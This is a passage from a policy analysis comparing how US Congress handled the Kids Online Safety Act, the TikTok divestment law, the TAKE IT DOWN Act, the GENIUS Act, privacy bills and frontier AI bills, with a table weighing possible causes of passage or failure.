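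Public pressure got KOSA a markup. In May Ted Cruz promised one to parents who had rallied at the Capitol, telling them that Congress should protect children even if it achieved nothing else (The Washington Times (2026)). He later canceled his frontier AI markup, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. His committee approved KOSA by voice vote on August 5 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). Parents at the session held pictures of their dead children (Liu (2026), *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). Frontier AI had no comparable group whose presence in a committee room could make it awkward for a chair to do nothing.

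By then the bill had 75 Senate sponsors (Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026)), so a filibuster could not have stopped it. John Thune still had to find floor time for it. Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, who opposed the duty of care, told The Record that Thune might prefer to avoid the cloture process. There is no sign that the Senate had voted on the bill by December 4.

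Senators also tried to pass other online safety measures through the annual defense bill. In June, Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, filed several as amendments, according to Axios. One was the STOP CSAM Act, which would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Hawley announced in July that the Senate's version of the defense bill included the act, and a vote was likely in the week after December 4 (Mullin, 2026, *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote*).

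KOSA had advantages that frontier AI bills lacked, and it got much further. The House and Senate each passed a version, but they did so in different Congresses, and the versions imposed different duties. Public attention seems to have been enough to win votes, but not to get the two chambers to agree on how strict the law should be.

The same disagreement could easily have stopped a frontier AI bill later, because the draft that Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated in 2026 also relied on a duty of care. The free speech objection would have been weaker, because a duty to prevent a biological attack does not require a company to judge teenagers' posts. But House leaders also objected that KOSA's duty could expose companies to negligence lawsuits, and that objection could apply to AI developers too, depending on who could enforce the duty.

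### TikTok

The TikTok law is the best evidence that Congress can act quickly against a company that lobbies hard. ByteDance, TikTok's parent, spent nearly $9 million on federal lobbying in 2023. On March 7, 2024, TikTok used its app to urge users to call their representatives, and the calls overwhelmed congressional offices. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0 that day, and the full House passed it 352 to 65 the following week.

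The TikTok bill then slowed in the Senate, where leaders didn't schedule a vote and Cantwell, whose committee had jurisdiction, wanted to give ByteDance more time to find a buyer. In April House leaders extended the deadline from six months to nine and put the bill in a package with aid to Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. A senator who wanted to stop the TikTok provision would now have had to hold up the aid as well. The Senate passed the package 79 to 18, and President Biden signed it on April 24.

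A broader bill had failed the year before. The RESTRICT Act, which Mark Warner and Thune introduced in March 2023, would have let the Commerce Secretary review and ban technology from several hostile countries. The Biden White House endorsed it, but critics in both parties said it gave the Commerce Department too much power, and no committee marked it up. Also in March 2023, Rand Paul blocked Josh Hawley's request for unanimous consent to ban TikTok. The 2024 bill avoided most of the argument about officials' discretion by naming ByteDance in its text.

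Frontier AI bills met very similar opposition. Paul blocked John Kennedy's shutdown bill the same way in 2026, and Cruz objected that Warner's AI bill gave the Commerce Department too much authority. Neither kind of objection stopped the TikTok legislation, because its sponsors adopted a narrower text and House leaders attached it to another bill. But a frontier AI law could hardly be as narrow, because it has to specify which future models it covers and what happens when one fails a test, and someone has to make those judgments.

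ByteDance was also an easy target because it was foreign, members could attend classified briefings about the threat, and American rivals such as Meta stood to gain its users. Its defeat is therefore weak evidence of whether Congress would override Google, Meta and Microsoft on a matter they all cared about. Voters hadn't demanded the law. Pew found support for a TikTok ban fell from 50 percent in March 2023 to 38 percent that autumn.

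Donald Trump, who had turned against a TikTok ban in 2024, took office the day after the deadline for a sale and repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. The sale of most of TikTok's American business to a new joint venture did not close until January 2026. An unwilling administration could neglect a frontier AI law at least as easily if that law depended on the Commerce Secretary to suspend dangerous models.

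### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Cruz and Klobuchar could not agree on who should test frontier models, but they had already worked together to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The law made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in December 2024. Leaders then included it in a year-end spending package, which collapsed when Trump and Elon Musk attacked the package for other reasons. This delayed the bill by only a few months. The Senate passed it again in February 2025, Melania Trump campaigned for it, and the House approved it 409 to 2 in April. Trump signed it on May 19.

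Large platforms, including Meta and Google, supported the bill. Most already banned such images, so the new duty mainly required them to act faster. Nearly every state had its own law, and the federal one left those in place. The Federal Trade Commission, an existing agency, would enforce the removal rule, so the sponsors did not have to choose a new regulator. Cruz and Klobuchar had to settle all of these questions for frontier AI.

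Civil liberties groups objected to this bill too. They warned that people would file false requests to remove lawful images and that platforms, with 48 hours to decide, would usually comply. Johnson held a vote anyway, so free speech objections do not always stop a bill in his House. The objections were weaker here because the bill covered one kind of image that almost nobody defends, while KOSA covered broad harms such as depression.

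A bill can be narrow and popular and still not pass. The DEFIANCE Act would let people sue over intimate images of themselves that others had made with AI. It passed the Senate in January 2026, but the House had not taken it up by November, when Paris Hilton campaigned for it in Washington, according to Mollenkamp. The bill resembles the TAKE IT DOWN Act in subject and breadth, and the clearest difference is that nobody in the White House made it a personal cause.

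### The GENIUS Act

The GENIUS Act of July 2025 comes closest of the three laws to regulating an industry. It requires companies that issue stablecoins to hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of coins, publish their reserves each month and follow anti-money-laundering rules. The cryptocurrency industry had campaigned for such a law. Many banks and payment companies hesitated to use stablecoins while their legal status was uncertain, so regulation would bring the issuers new customers.

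Frontier AI developers do not have this reason to want a law, because they can already sell their models to almost anyone. The main commercial benefit Congress could offer them was relief from state laws, which helps explain why preemption became a condition of so many federal proposals.

The bill also advanced after the Senate Banking Committee changed chairs. Sherrod Brown, a crypto skeptic, led the committee until he lost his seat in the 2024 election, and the crypto industry took credit for his defeat. His successor as chair, Tim Scott, got the bill through committee 18 to 6 in March 2025, with five Democrats in favor.

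On May 8 the bill failed a cloture vote, 48 to 49. Democrats wanted stronger consumer protections, and many objected to the Trump family's crypto businesses. The negotiators changed the text, and 11 days later the Senate voted 66 to 32 to advance the bill, then passed it 68 to 30 in June. In July a group of House Republicans blocked a procedural vote until Trump met with them, and the House then passed the bill 308 to 122.

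Thune was therefore willing to lose a vote as a step in a negotiation. He learned from the failed vote roughly how many Democrats he needed, and the Democrats had to say what they wanted. Some of those who held out had supported the bill before, so he had good reason to expect a deal. No leader tried this with frontier AI. If Thune had brought up the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill and lost, there would at least be a record of which senators opposed it.

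The sponsors also compromised on state regulation. An issuer with up to $10 billion in coins may choose a state regulator if that state's rules are substantially similar to the federal ones. Size thresholds can help settle a dispute over state authority, but they would be less useful for frontier AI, because safety groups most want states to regulate the largest companies.

### The causes side by side

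The table compares the bills on each proposed cause. "State laws" means a serious dispute over whether to override them, and "committee conflict" means a dispute between committee chairs over a bill's text or over jurisdiction. The entries are judgments, and another reader could reasonably disagree with several.

| Bill | Result | Industry | State laws | Committee conflict | President | China argument | Public attention | Vehicle |
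|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 2022 | Cleared House committee | Divided | Yes | Yes, House and Senate | Biden wanted a privacy law | Minor | Low | None |
| American Privacy Rights Act, 2024 | Cleared subcommittee | Divided | Yes | Little | Biden wanted a privacy law | Minor | Low | None |
| SECURE Data Act, 2026 | Hearing | Business groups in favor | Yes | None known | No known campaign | Used for a light federal law | Low | None |
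| Kids Online Safety Act, 2022–2026 | Passed Senate in 2024; weaker version passed House in 2026 | Divided, mostly opposed | Yes, until June 2026 | Yes, House and Senate | Biden in favor; Trump White House offered a trade | Minor | High | None |
| Frontier AI bills, 2023–2026 | No recorded floor vote | Divided | Yes, from 2025 | Little | Biden in favor; Trump mostly opposed | Used against | Low, then rising | None |
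| TikTok law, 2024 | Enacted | Target opposed; rivals stood to gain | No | Little | Biden in favor | Used for | High | Foreign aid package |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Enacted | In favor | No | None known | Trump strongly in favor | None | Moderate | Passed alone |
| GENIUS Act, 2025 | Enacted | Strongly in favor | Settled by compromise | Little | Trump strongly in favor | Minor | Low | Passed alone |

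The results match the industry's positions fairly well. Congress enacted two laws that most of the affected companies supported and one that applied to a single foreign-owned company. None of the three imposed costly duties on large American technology companies as a group against their wishes. But industry support was not enough to get a bill passed. Business groups have not yet won the privacy law they want, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic could not get a floor vote on a bill to make the AI Safety Institute permanent.

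Disputes over state laws fit the outcomes about as well. Every stalled privacy bill involved such a dispute, while the bills that passed avoided or settled theirs. The 2024 frontier AI bills are an exception, because they stalled before any state had a frontier safety law. KOSA is another, because it remained stalled after Guthrie and Pallone had settled the dispute over state laws in the House.

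All three enacted laws had the support of the president who signed them. But Biden also asked Congress for a privacy law and urged the House to pass KOSA, and Congress enacted neither, so the comparison does not show that Trump's opposition to frontier rules was decisive. A president's support seems to help most when the president's party controls the chamber where the bill is stuck, as it did when Trump pressed House Republicans to pass the GENIUS Act.

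The other causes are weaker predictors of which bills passed. Public attention was high for both TikTok and KOSA and low for stablecoins. Only one of the enacted laws had to be attached to a larger bill to pass. Concern about China helped pass the TikTok law and the ban on selling data to adversaries, but members also used it to argue for weaker rules on privacy and AI. Such concern seems to increase support for rules that mainly hurt a Chinese company or the Chinese government, and opposition to rules that mainly bind American companies.

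The table omits party division and the 60-vote rule because every bill faced them. The GENIUS Act passed the same Senate, under the same majority leader, that never voted on a frontier AI bill. The 60-vote rule made passage harder, but it can't by itself explain why the GENIUS Act passed and the frontier AI bills did not.

House leaders wanted a vote on all three bills that passed. In contrast, Pelosi stopped the 2022 privacy bill, Republican leaders opposed its 2024 successor, and Johnson kept KOSA and frontier AI bills off the floor. This pattern is largely expected, since a bill can hardly pass the House without its leaders' help, but it does show that leaders of both parties were prepared to shelve technology bills that had broad support among members.

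### Limits of the comparison

Eight cases are too few to separate these causes. They were chosen from the most prominent technology bills of the period after their results were known, so they are not a random sample. The three privacy bills were successive attempts at the same law, so they provide less evidence than three unrelated failures would.

A cause could match the results by chance. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each of the table's seven causes was present in each of the eight cases. The chance that at least one cause would match all eight results in the expected direction is about 3 percent. Allowing one mismatch raises it to 22 percent, and allowing two raises it to about two in three. Industry position and state laws each have at least one mismatch.

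The bills also differed in strength, which is a more serious problem for the comparison. A bill that would cost companies little attracts less lobbying, gives states less to lose and needs a less powerful regulator. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was mild in all these ways, so it may have passed because of industry support, the absence of a preemption dispute or its small demands. Separating these explanations would require a strong bill that the industry supported or a weak one that it opposed. Kennedy's shutdown bill was fairly weak and still failed, but he had asked to skip every normal legislative stage.

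Changes to a single bill are more informative, because the subject, the leaders and the president stay the same. The KIDS Act passed committee on a party-line vote in March 2026 and won two-thirds of the House in June. One of the main changes between those votes was a concession allowing stricter state laws. Ted Lieu, a leader of the House Democrats' AI commission, which had rejected the Obernolte-Trahan draft that same month, voted for the package and praised it for setting a minimum standard, according to Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*. The deal also added privacy protections that Democrats wanted, so the concession may not have been enough alone. Still, it is a rare case of Republican committee leaders making that concession and gaining a floor vote in return. Guthrie, who chairs the committee that held the FRONTIER Act, did not make the same offer on that bill.
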